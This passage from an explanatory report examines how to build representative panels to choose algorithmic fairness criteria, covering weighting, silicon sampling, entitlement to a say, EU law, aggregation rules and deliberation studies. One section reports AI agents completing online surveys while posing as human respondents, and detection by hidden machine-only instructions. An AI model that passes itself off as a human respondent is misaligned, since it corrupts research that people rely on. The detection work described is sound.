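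Sana and colleagues tested two ways of using the lottery. A hard panel draws one set of raters and discards everyone else's judgements. A soft panel keeps all the raters but weights each by their chance of being drawn. If Lᵢ is the model's average error on rater i's comparisons, πᵢ is that rater's chance of being drawn, and k is the size of the panel, then

average hard-panel error over all possible draws = (1/k) × sum of πᵢ × Lᵢ = soft-panel error

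Suppose a hard panel of four must have two people with degrees and two without, drawn from eight raters with degrees and two without. Both raters without degrees are certain to be drawn, and each graduate has a 25% chance. The soft panel keeps all ten raters and weights each by their chance of being drawn, so the non-graduates have a total weight of 2 and the graduates have 8 × 0.25 = 2. This produces the same balance as the hard panel without discarding six graduates' answers.

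The researchers set quotas for seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members. They compared this panel with the full pool, the soft panel, and a ready-made PRISM subset meant to represent the US.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 |
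| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Ready-made US subset | 230 | 9,541 |
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 |

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, judged the resulting models against 75 principles from an earlier exercise in which about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on rules for AI. It wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. The hard panel's model ranked first, followed by the models trained on the US subset, the soft panel and the full pool. In direct comparisons using the largest models, the hard panel's answer beat the full pool's 61.8% of the time, and the soft panel's answer did so 52.0% of the time.

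The result is encouraging for panel selection, but demographic balance probably doesn't fully explain it. Under the formula, the hard and soft panels have the same balance on average, yet the hard panel did much better. One possible reason is that every model received the same number of training steps, so the hard panel's few comparisons were repeated about 20 times each and the full pool's only twice. When Sana and colleagues retrained the hard-panel and US-subset models with fewer steps, the models ranked in the same order, but the gaps shrank. Chance is another possible reason, because they drew only one hard panel for the main experiment. The soft panel's small advantage may also come partly from a rule that stopped raters who made many comparisons from counting for more.

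The panel also shows how a group can match a population's traits without belonging to that population. The quotas described US adults, but only 56 of the 145 members took part from the US, and 27 were from the UK. The researchers allowed members from outside the US because they needed a larger pool to fill the quotas. The seven traits also did not include politics.

### What weighting cannot repair

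An organiser can weight responses only by traits that respondents report and whose share of the population is known. The census does not count people who have attended a bail hearing, for example, so an organiser cannot use weighting to correct for a shortage of them, even though Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found signs that such people judge fairness differently.

Weighting also can't include people who never join, because it only adjusts how much each participant counts. The Slovenian probability panel accepted members only online, although 12% of people in Slovenia did not use the internet. Someone who distrusts institutions may avoid both banks and surveys, and a lender may need to hear about that distrust.

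Even a perfect random sample may include too few members of a small group to estimate their views precisely. If 2% of adults have been refused a loan in the past year, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them, and an estimate of their views could be off by 22 points either way. Giving those 20 people more weight would not make the estimate more precise. The remedy is to recruit extra members of the group, analyse their answers separately, and give each of them less weight in the overall result. An outside researcher may have no list of refused applicants, but the lender does and could sample from it at random. That sample would still miss people who were put off from applying. Whether refused applicants deserve more than a proportionate say is a separate question about entitlement.

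### False identities and AI-written answers

All these corrections assume that respondents are who they claim to be. Pew Research Center found good reason to doubt this in opt-in samples. Only 0.1% of US adults received three or four of the benefits it asked about, which included food stamps and workers' compensation. In the opt-in samples, 6% to 9% said they had, as did 15% to 19% of those who said they were under 30 or Hispanic. Most likely, some people answer yes to everything to avoid being screened out of a paid survey, and also give false ages and ethnicities. If a sample seems short of young Hispanic adults, weighting would give the least honest respondents the most influence. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that standard adjustments assume accurate answers.

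Language models make it easier to cheat on surveys, but estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents, which are programs that complete a survey on their own. Their tests included checks of typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. At least one of the five best tests was failed by 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% of Mechanical Turk workers recruited through the firm CloudResearch, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. The Mechanical Turk sample had only 100 people, and some may have failed because they pasted in text themselves, but the difference between platforms is still large enough to matter. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026.

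Zhang and colleagues also showed that such responses can distort a result. When respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the Mechanical Turk average was 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people who answered in person. Without the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

Participants who use a chatbot to help with their answers are a separate problem. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their submissions. About 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of the 712,930 submissions were made with its help. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64% of those submissions. The true rate could be higher, because the study did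 not cover other chatbots, or lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

An average of 1% across all studies can hide much higher rates on some tasks. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on a major platform said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. The AI-written answers were more alike than human ones. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open question, though some may not have been using AI.

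Workers' use of AI is a problem for fairness research because asking people to explain a criterion in their own words is one of the better checks on whether they understand it, and a chatbot can explain equalized odds well. Asking people to choose from a list doesn't prevent AI use either. More than half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, and 55% involved opinions or other personal responses. Of the submissions known to have broken an explicit ban on AI, all 60 with a known payment decision were paid.

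Most of the crowd studies behind current claims about fairness preferences predate ChatGPT, so their main problem is who took part rather than AI-generated answers. Anyone repeating them now should use several hidden tests for AI use and choose the platform carefully. Probability panels are harder to exploit because members cannot open several accounts or take surveys all day. Pew Research Center calculates that five fake accounts could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, while someone using AI to answer Pew's own surveys could make about $22.

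### Can language models stand in for missing people?

A researcher whose panel has only seven moderates could try adding a few hundred simulated ones. In silicon sampling, a language model receives a description such as "a conservative woman in her sixties" and answers the survey as that person. Early results were promising. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues in which GPT-3's simulated answers to a US election survey correlated with real people's answers at 0.90 to 0.94.

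Recent tests that measure more than overall agreement have produced much less favourable results. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with real answers to four questions in the World Values Survey, an international study. It grouped people by traits such as country, age and education, and scored accuracy and structure from 0 to 1. Accuracy measures how close the simulated answers are to each group's real ones, and structure measures how well the model reproduces which groups are alike and which differ. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median score was 0.83 for accuracy and 0.06 for structure. Giving every group the overall average matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of the 164. Training models on Mexican survey data moved their answers closer to the Mexican average but did not make the differences between groups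 more realistic.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole people instead of single answers. They treated each person as a set of 100 answers and measured how far real people were from the nearest simulated person. They divided this by the distance between real people, so a second sample of humans would score about 1. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two US surveys. A crude program that picked each answer separately, based only on the share of real people who gave it, scored 1.16 and 1.25. The program had an advantage because it used the real results, but its scores show that matching the percentages is weak evidence that simulated people resemble real ones. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, likewise found that neither role-play prompts nor training on a group's own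 writing reproduced how people's opinions go together.

These failures matter most when simulated answers are used to fill gaps in a panel. An organiser with too few conservatives needs to know how conservatives differ from liberals, and the models are worst at reproducing such differences. Pew Research Center reports that simulated answers tend to stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republicans less well than Democrats. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites earlier research in Singapore that found simulations more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

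Language models also have more trouble simulating answers to unfamiliar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer, but the pattern is plausible because models are trained on countless polls about presidents and very few about equalized odds. Newer models may do better, but a lender could find out only by surveying the people it had hoped to simulate.

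## Who is entitled to a say, and how much should each judgement count?

Every method of building a representative panel needs a target population, and statistics can't determine which one to use. The lender could aim for a panel that resembles all adults in the country, everyone who applies for a loan, or the minorities whom banks once refused to serve. A good sample of one of these populations would usually be a poor sample of the others. To choose between them, the lender has to decide who is entitled to a say.

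### Representative of whom?

At least five populations have a plausible claim.

| Target population | In the lender's case | Reason to give them a say |
|---|---|---|
| General public | All adults in the country | Equal citizenship |
| Decision subjects | Applicants | Being affected |
| Groups with a history of discrimination | Minorities whom banks once excluded | Having more at stake |
| Users | Loan officers who act on the predictions | Being affected at work, and knowing the work |
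| Domain experts | Credit analysts, statisticians, lawyers | Knowing more |

Equal citizenship gives every adult one vote, on the ground that nobody's moral opinion is worth more than anyone else's. It suits public systems best. Courts act in the name of all citizens, so all citizens have a claim to help decide how a bail algorithm treats defendants. But most adults will never be defendants, and they can outvote those who will. A defender of the principle can reply that people with nothing to gain judge more impartially, which is why courts keep a defendant's relatives off the jury. That is a good reason to ask the public, but impartial people can also overlook things. In the hiring experiment by Estornell and colleagues, the people choosing an algorithm seemed readier to accept its use of parents' income than the workers it rejected were.

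Decision subjects, such as loan applicants, have a more direct claim to a say because the system changes what happens to them. Their interest in being approved is less of a problem than it seems, because a fairness criterion governs whole groups and few applicants can work out which one would get them a loan. The lender can reduce the problem further by asking people before it decides on their applications.

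People are also affected to different degrees. A refused mortgage can determine where a family lives, while a bad loan costs each shareholder almost nothing. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. This supports giving a larger say to groups that have faced discrimination, because another wrongful refusal adds to the effects of earlier ones.

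Someone then has to decide which groups qualify, and Lima and colleagues found that Americans disagree about who is marginalised. An organiser can start from the traits that discrimination law already protects, which at least means the organiser does not choose the list. Members of a group also disagree with one another. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, people who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness before performance. This is not really an objection to asking them, because people's right to a say does not depend on their holding an unusual view.

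Experts can point out facts that applicants may not know, such as the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity when repayment rates differ. But experts can know what a criterion does without knowing whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They might reply that a vote by people who misunderstand the options should count for little, and the 53% average score in Saha and colleagues' second comprehension test gives that reply some support. It is sensible for experts to explain the consequences of each option and for others to choose, but experts still have considerable power if they also write the list of options.

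Even within one organisation, people with relevant knowledge can want different things. In *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions* (2023), Nakao and Yokota describe workshops they held with a bank's data scientists and loan officers. Only the data scientists needed information on sensitive traits such as gender. The loan officers wanted a way to flag "questionable" information that the model should not use. Nakao and Yokota infer that the data scientists saw fairness as the absence of discriminatory bias, while the loan officers saw it as agreement with their own intuition. Loan officers can tell a lender whether a rule is workable, but their intuition may come from the same past decisions that made the data unfair.

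Nakao and Yokota also distinguish direct recipients of a decision from indirect ones, who are affected through their relationship with a direct recipient. Direct and indirect recipients sometimes have the same interests. A recruitment agency that earns a commission on each hire wants few qualified candidates rejected, as the candidates do. But an insurer that pays for treatment wants few people wrongly diagnosed with a disease, whereas a patient may be more afraid of a missed disease. If being affected entitles someone to a say, the insurer is entitled to one too.

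### Who decides who decides?

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that a group cannot settle its own membership by a vote, because it would first have to know who its members were. Some other principle has to determine who can vote. Goodin considers the best candidate to be the affected-interests principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

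The most natural version of the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and what it decides depends on who is in it. The lender in the worked example at the start faces this problem. Its model approves 20 people from group B under predictive parity, 32 under equalized odds and 50 under demographic parity, so for 30 people the choice of criterion determines whether they get a loan. If the lender wants a panel of "people our model refuses", it can't identify them until it has chosen the criterion they are supposed to help choose.

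Goodin's solution is to include everyone who could be affected by any possible outcome. The lender could easily include all applicants instead of only those refused, but it would also have to include people who would apply if the rule were different, borrowers whose interest rates would rise to cover extra defaults, and perhaps the businesses where those borrowers spend their money. Goodin accepts that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Where that is impractical, Goodin suggests limiting what a group may decide so that it cannot harm outsiders, or making it compensate those it harms.

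These fallbacks are more useful to a lender than the principle. Discrimination law already limits what any panel could approve, and a complaints procedure can offer redress to people the panel left out. The lender could also include people who are only slightly affected but give their judgements little weight. This avoids a sharp boundary, but it shifts the argument from who is included to how much each person's judgement should count.

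Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) places the membership question in a wider framework. Baum argues that society has no single collective view waiting to be discovered. Anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's values must make three sets of decisions:

- standing: whose views count
- measurement: how to find out what those views are
- aggregation: how to combine them

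Designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because it would need instructions about whom to consult before it could consult anyone. The decisions also constrain one another. If the lender gives standing to children who will one day need loans, it has to measure their views through adults who speak for them. If it asks only yes-or-no questions, it has no numbers to average.

Baum adds that designers who consult nobody still have to decide whose interests count. A lender that adopts equalized odds on an expert's advice has already decided to compare applicants who repay with others who repay, and to leave out people who were discouraged from applying.

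### What the law requires

European law leaves nearly all of this to the organisation. As of December 2026, neither of the two main EU laws on the subject requires a lender to ask applicants which fairness criterion it should meet.

| Provision | What it requires towards affected people | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 35 | Seek their views on data processing, where appropriate | In force |
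| AI Act, Article 26 | Tell them that a high-risk system is used to make or assist decisions about them | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Assess risks to their fundamental rights | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Recital 96 | Nothing, but suggests involving their representatives | Not binding |
| AI Act, Article 95 | Nothing, but encourages voluntary codes that include participation | Voluntary |

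The closest thing to a duty to consult is in the GDPR. Before an organisation processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, it must assess the impact. *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* (Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues) notes that the organisation must also "seek the views of data subjects or their representatives" where appropriate. That qualification gives organisations a lot of room to decide not to consult. The duty also concerns the processing as a whole, so a lender could comply without mentioning fairness criteria.

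The AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An EU lender that uses AI for credit scoring must therefore complete an assessment, but it could do so without speaking to an applicant. It must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

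The Act mentions involving affected groups in this assessment only in its recitals, which explain the reasons for a law but do not create duties by themselves. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of groups likely to be affected, independent experts and civil society organisations. The stated purpose is to collect information, so even when organisations choose to involve affected people, those people provide evidence but have no share in the decision. Ullstein and colleagues compared the recitals with the Act's articles and found no binding requirement for participation beyond informing people.

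Most of these rules do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly because, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the technical standards were late. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring start on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid the assessment.

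The rules could still become more demanding in practice. The Act requires a questionnaire to help organisations complete the assessment, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invited comments on a draft. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) had already called stakeholder engagement essential to these assessments. Adding a question about whom the organisation consulted would be a small but useful change, because the regulator could see when an organisation gave no answer.

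US federal efforts have gone further. Ullstein and colleagues cite the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill reintroduced in June 2025 that would require developers to "meaningfully consult" stakeholders when they assess an algorithm's impact. A 2023 executive order told federal agencies to engage with affected communities, but the government later revoked it. Neither measure specifies how much an affected person's view should count.

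### The same votes, different winners

Suppose the lender asks 100 people to choose between two fairness criteria, X and Y. Eighty of them will never be subject to the model, and they favour X by 65% to 35%. The other 20 are decision subjects, and they favour Y by 90% to 10%. X therefore has 52 + 2 = 54 supporters, and Y has 28 + 18 = 46.

| Aggregation rule | X | Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 54% | 46% | X |
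| Each decision subject counts 1.5 times | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| Each decision subject counts twice | 46.7% | 53.3% | Y |
| Each group has half the weight | 37.5% | 62.5% | Y |
| A majority in both groups is required | 65% and 10% | 35% and 90% | Neither |

Each person's judgement is the same in every row of the table. The lender has to pick a rule before it has a result, and whether any of these results could justify X or Y is a separate question.

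Majority voting is simple and treats every participant alike, but it ignores how much people care and how much they stand to lose. Even if all 20 decision subjects chose Y, Y would lose by 52 votes to 48. This is the tyranny-of-the-majority objection, that a group can lose every vote on the matters that affect it most, however united it is. Majority voting can also hide dissent. In *Elicited Adaptation*, ten annotators voted on which defendants were similar. Six of them could have outvoted the same four on every pair, and the resulting standard would not have shown that the four disagreed.

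Equal group weights prevent this by giving decision subjects half the vote, however few they are. In the example, each decision subject counts as much as four other people. If only two of the 100 people were decision subjects, each would count as much as 49 others. One of them changing their mind would move the result by 25 percentage points, so two unusual volunteers could decide the outcome.

The result also depends on how the organiser draws the groups. Suppose the lender splits the 80 unaffected people into four groups of 20, such as savers, shareholders, employees and other citizens, and each group favours X by 65% to 35%. If each of the five groups then gets a fifth of the weight, X wins again, by 54% to 46%. In the job-matching study, the three small clusters that favoured fairness measures contained 11% of participants, but would get 60% of the vote if all five clusters had equal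 weight. The organiser should therefore fix the groups before anyone sees the answers, for reasons that don't depend on how the groups vote. Exercises that combine the views of patients and professionals on organ allocation face the same problem.

Weighting by stake avoids giving a group the same power whatever its size, but nobody has a unit for comparing stakes such as the home a refused applicant may lose and the confidence in banks a citizen may lose. Organisers often don't need an exact weight, though. Here, Y wins if a decision subject counts for more than 1.5 other people. Anyone who thinks a refused applicant has at least twice as much at stake as a bystander can therefore support Y without settling whether the right figure is two or ten. If the threshold had been 30, the case for Y would be much weaker.

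A protected veto lets a group block an option without letting it impose one. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares such protections to a two-chamber parliament. If a two-thirds majority of decision subjects could reject a criterion, they would reject X. If the other 80 people could also block a criterion by a simple majority, they would reject Y, and the lender would keep whatever model it already had, which may be the worst outcome for the people the veto was meant to protect. Nakao and Yokota want decision systems to produce results that all stakeholders agree on, which amounts to giving everyone a veto. A veto works best when the default is safe, for example when the lender must have a person review each application until the groups agree.

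Another option is to minimise the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied group. X would disappoint 90% of decision subjects and Y would disappoint 65% of the others, so this rule selects Y. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* cites a project that used a similar rule for rationing medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but warns that groups could manipulate such a rule by exaggerating.

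### Why an average can shut out a minority

Averaging seems like a natural compromise when people give numbers instead of votes. Suppose the lender asks people how much weight, from 0 to 1, to put on equality relative to accuracy. The 80 unaffected people want 0.2 and the 20 decision subjects want 0.9. The average is 0.34, so the smaller group moves the result in proportion to its size.

But people can do better by exaggerating. If the decision subjects say 1 instead of 0.9, the average rises to 0.36. If the other group then says 0 instead of 0.2, the average falls to 0.2, which is what that group wanted. The decision subjects can't push it back up because they are already at the top of the scale.

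Machine-learning researchers have proposed averaging for more complicated choices. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. In this system, each possible outcome of a car accident is a list of features, and each voter has a set of weights for those features. A voter's score for an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that voter's weight for it. The system averages the voters' weights, and the car would choose the outcome that scores higher under the averaged weights.

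In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton worked out what this does to a minority. They considered two groups and assumed that everyone within a group has the same weights. Each set of weights can be drawn as an arrow. Only the arrow's direction matters, because direction determines which of two outcomes scores higher. The angle between the groups' arrows then determines how often they disagree:

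share of choices in dispute = angle between the groups / 180°

The average is an arrow that lies between the two and closer to the majority's. The minority wins a share of the disputes equal to

angle between the average and the majority / angle between the groups

A minority of 20% might expect to win 20% of disputes. The formulas give it less, even when everybody answers honestly.

| Choices on which the groups disagree | Disputes that a 20% minority wins |
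|---|---|
| 33% | 18% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 67% | 12% |
| 83% | 6% |

The minority loses the most influence when its views differ most from the majority's. If the two groups' views are arrows pointing in nearly opposite directions, adding the minority's smaller arrow mainly shortens the majority's and hardly turns it. Since only direction matters, most of the minority's contribution is lost.

Strategic answers make things worse for the minority. Feffer and colleagues proved that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can find an answer that makes the average match its own true preference. If the two groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answer, the majority wins every dispute. For a 20% minority, no such point exists when the groups disagree on more than about 92% of choices. The researchers argue informally that group members need not coordinate to answer this way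 if they know the group sizes and where the average points.

Few crowd workers know that much about other participants, so strategic answers are a greater danger on a small stakeholder panel, where bank staff and consumer advocates may know each other's positions well. The finding about honest answers matters more for surveys because it doesn't require anyone to answer strategically, but it depends on two groups with uniform views. The researchers expect similar problems in more varied populations, though the percentages in the table would change.

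Feffer and colleagues considered two replacements for the average. One takes the median of each weight separately, which removes an individual's incentive to exaggerate, but in their two-group setting the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. The other is random dictatorship, which picks one participant by lottery and applies that person's preferences to everybody. Nobody has a reason to lie, and a 20% minority gets its way 20% of the time on average. In the lender's vote, Y would have a 46% chance of winning.

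Random dictatorship is fairer than it sounds if a system makes many separate choices and holds a new lottery for each. It is a poor way to choose a single fairness criterion for thousands of loans, because 99 of the 100 answers would have no effect. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can resolve a serious conflict of values and recommend also giving people ways to debate.

### Giving each group's model a vote

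Equal group weights can also be built into a trained model. The content moderation study by Lerner and colleagues compared a standard model with an ensemble trained on annotations from the same people. The standard model gave each annotation equal weight, so groups with more annotators had more influence. The ensemble took a majority vote among separate models for each gender, racial group, age band and political affiliation.

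They tested both approaches on 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics. The ensemble was significantly more accurate for nine, and the standard model was not significantly better for any. The smallest combination was five non-White Republican women aged 38 or over, for whom balanced accuracy rose from 44.7% to 54.8%. It rose from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-White annotators as a whole, and from 63.0% to 68.4% for White annotators. Annotators under 38 were the only broad group without a significant improvement.

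These gains are worthwhile, and results for the larger groups did not get worse. For that reason, equal weighting is probably not the whole explanation, since combining several models often improves accuracy regardless of who supplied the training data. A fairer test would compare the ensemble with one that combines the same number of models trained on randomly chosen annotators.

The ensemble also gives the five women less of a voice than their improved score suggests. No model represents their combination of traits, so their answers are mixed with those of all women, all non-White annotators, all older annotators and all Republicans. Any view that only the five share would probably be outweighed at each stage. Their score of 54.8% is still close to random guessing. Because the models learned from guesses about the average American's opinion, the experiment shows how to predict a group's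 guesses better but doesn't show how to follow its values.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues' method lets developers choose explicitly whose judgement a model should follow. They applied it to toxicity in online comments, using a dataset in which five annotators had rated each of 107,620 comments from 0 to 4. If ratings of 1 or more count as toxic, annotators disagreed 36% of the time. A standard model learns one answer for each comment, so it tends to reproduce the largest group's judgement.

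Jury learning works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each of the dataset's 17,280 annotators would rate a new comment, based on their past ratings, their traits and the text.
2. The developer fills 12 seats by description, for example six women and six men, or four Black jurors.
3. The computer draws many juries that fit the description and predicts every juror's rating.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and uses the median jury's result.

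The developer can also see how often juries of the same make-up would have disagreed, and the smallest change in the seats that would reverse a decision. The seats can depend on the case. In one imagined example, a news site reserves four of the 12 seats for the group a story is about, such as women for stories about women's rights. This applies the affected-interests principle to each comment separately.

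The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Compared with the people whose ratings would ordinarily shape the model, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. The juries changed 14% of the classifications, so who is on the jury makes a practical difference, at least for comments. The study did not ask anyone to choose between fairness criteria.

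However, the jurors don't vote themselves; a model predicts their votes. An error of 0.62 is large on a scale where one point separates harmless comments from toxic ones. Drawing many juries reduces the effect of scattered errors, but not of errors about a whole group. Lerner and colleagues found that their models were worse at predicting the judgements of non-White and younger annotators, so the predictions for seats reserved for these groups may be less accurate.

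A deeper problem is that the developer allocates the seats. Gordon and colleagues defend jury learning as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". A company with other intentions could try different juries until one gave the verdicts it wanted, and the tool for finding the smallest change to a jury that would flip its verdict would make this easier. However, outsiders can inspect and challenge a list of seats, whereas the make-up of an ordinary training set often goes unnoticed. The sortition-weighted training that Sana and colleagues tested in 2026 gives the developer less discretion over weights because it ties them to population figures. This adopts the principle of equal citizenship, which rules out the extra seats for affected groups that jury learning was designed to allow.

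The lender could use the same approach to test its own vote. If decision subjects held three of the 12 seats, X would receive an average of 6.15 votes and win narrowly, but if they held four, it would receive 5.6 and lose. If the lender publishes that threshold along with each group's answers, applicants and regulators can see that the choice between X and Y depends on a single seat, and can argue about who should have it.

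## What do discussion and direct involvement of affected people add?

A survey treats people's answers as fixed. If the lender's 100 people met before voting on X and Y, some might realize they had misread a criterion, some might change their minds, and the group might propose an option they hadn't been offered. People might also give way to whoever talked most.

### Reasons behind a yes or no

Asking people for their reasons can change what their answers seem to mean, even without group discussion. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 people about software that helps staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used such a tool since 2016. Eight participants were social work students, five of whom had experience in the job, and four were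 parents. In video calls of about 90 minutes, the participants thought aloud as they explored artificial cases modelled on the county's records.

The researchers asked whether a fair tool should meet each of three criteria for five traits, including the child's age and the family's race. Participants supported equalized odds in 67% of their answers, demographic parity in 43%, and leaving the trait out of the model in 42%. Three of the 12 participants wanted demographic parity between age groups, while seven wanted it for the child's gender. Several said that very young children face more risk because they cannot describe what is happening to them, so a good tool should flag them more often.

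Participants' reasons also showed that they meant different things by "no". One parent rejected demographic parity because they thought a tool could be fair without it, and another because they thought forcing the rates to match would be manipulation. A survey would have counted both as opponents, although the first might have been pleased to see equal rates. Support for equalized odds was also conditional, because participants generally objected to making the tool less accurate for one group to match another's error rates, which is sometimes the only way to meet the criterion.

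Participants also compared 14 pairs of cases and agreed unanimously on one, giving priority to the more serious allegation. Cheng and colleagues saw no difference between social workers and parents, but with four parents they could have detected only a very large one. They recruited the parents through their own social media and parents' groups, not through child welfare services, so the interviews are weak evidence about what families under investigation think.

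### Negotiating a criterion

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, went a step further and had people negotiate. They recruited 18 people without AI expertise, mostly young adults, through public and university social media. The researchers describe them as decision subjects because AI decisions affect them, but did not look specifically for people who had been refused credit. The procedure has four steps:

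1. **Explain.** In a one-hour individual session, each person uses an interactive tool that shows how a credit-rating model performs on eight fairness criteria, down to individual applicants.
2. **Ask.** The person ranks three favourite criteria, says how much inequality is tolerable, and gives reasons.
3. **Review.** In a one-hour team session, members go over the definitions together.
4. **Negotiate.** The team chooses or devises a criterion that every member accepts.

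The first choices add up to 20 because two people could not separate their top two.

| First choice | People | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | Equal approval rates among people alike in a relevant way, such as employment |
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 | The same decision if only a protected trait changed |
| Consistency | 5 | Similar predictions for similar applicants |
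| Equalized odds | 1 | Equal true positive and false positive rates |
| Equal opportunity | 1 | Equal true positive rates |

Nobody put plain demographic parity first. The researchers then formed three teams of six, mixing people with different preferences. One person did not attend.

| Team | How it decided | What it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dropped unpopular options by majority, then debated a three-three split | Conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness as a backup |
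| 2 | Members defended their choices and nobody moved, so they looked for a compromise | Conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness and consistency as backups |
| 3 | Held a debate led by two members | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity |

Through discussion, Team 1 agreed on a workable procedure that was not on the list of eight criteria. Its members proposed checking the model by group first, then using counterfactual fairness to re-examine the case of anyone who complained. One member also explained to the others why similarity is hard to define, a problem this person had not fully grasped when working alone.

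The unanimity rule probably encouraged such combinations, because they let everyone keep something. Team 2 reached agreement even though none of its members had given up their first choice. Its members still disagreed widely about how large a gap between groups to allow, since the teams had to agree only on a criterion. One member had said that a gap of 30 percentage points was tolerable, while another had said that any gap was intolerable. A lender that could not satisfy both parts of a combination would still have to decide how far to relax each.

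In Team 3, two people dominated the discussion. If the five members who attended had voted according to their earlier rankings, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, conditional statistical parity would have beaten counterfactual fairness by 10 to 6. Yet the team put counterfactual fairness first, as one of the two dominant speakers had urged. One member who supported it in the debate had not ranked it at all beforehand. The team may have heard a better argument or merely a more forceful one, and the result alone cannot show which.

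By this scoring, conditional statistical parity would have won in all three teams. Luo and colleagues calculated that it also led across all 18 participants, with 36 points to 23 for consistency. They mention scoring as a fallback for groups that cannot agree, but regard it as a technical fix for a social problem.

### Direct involvement without a conversation

Larger studies have involved the public in designing or examining systems without bringing people together. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, asked visitors to a music-themed research website to help design a model that predicts who has US public health insurance. The 517 volunteers could give their views on up to eight decisions, such as whose data to use, whether to include race and sex, and how to test the model. Four of the decisions concerned the model itself,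 and the researchers built all 16,352 versions that those decisions allowed.

The most popular version used data on every racial group and came close to the best available balance of accuracy and equality. Volunteers also preferred to test the model on the whole population and to compare every racial group separately, whereas researchers often drop small groups or merge them. The volunteers split almost exactly in half between equal true positive rates and predictive parity as the fairness criterion. Public input therefore helped most with decisions where researchers had been taking shortcuts, such as which groups to compare, and least with the choice of criterion, which the impossibility proofs leave open.

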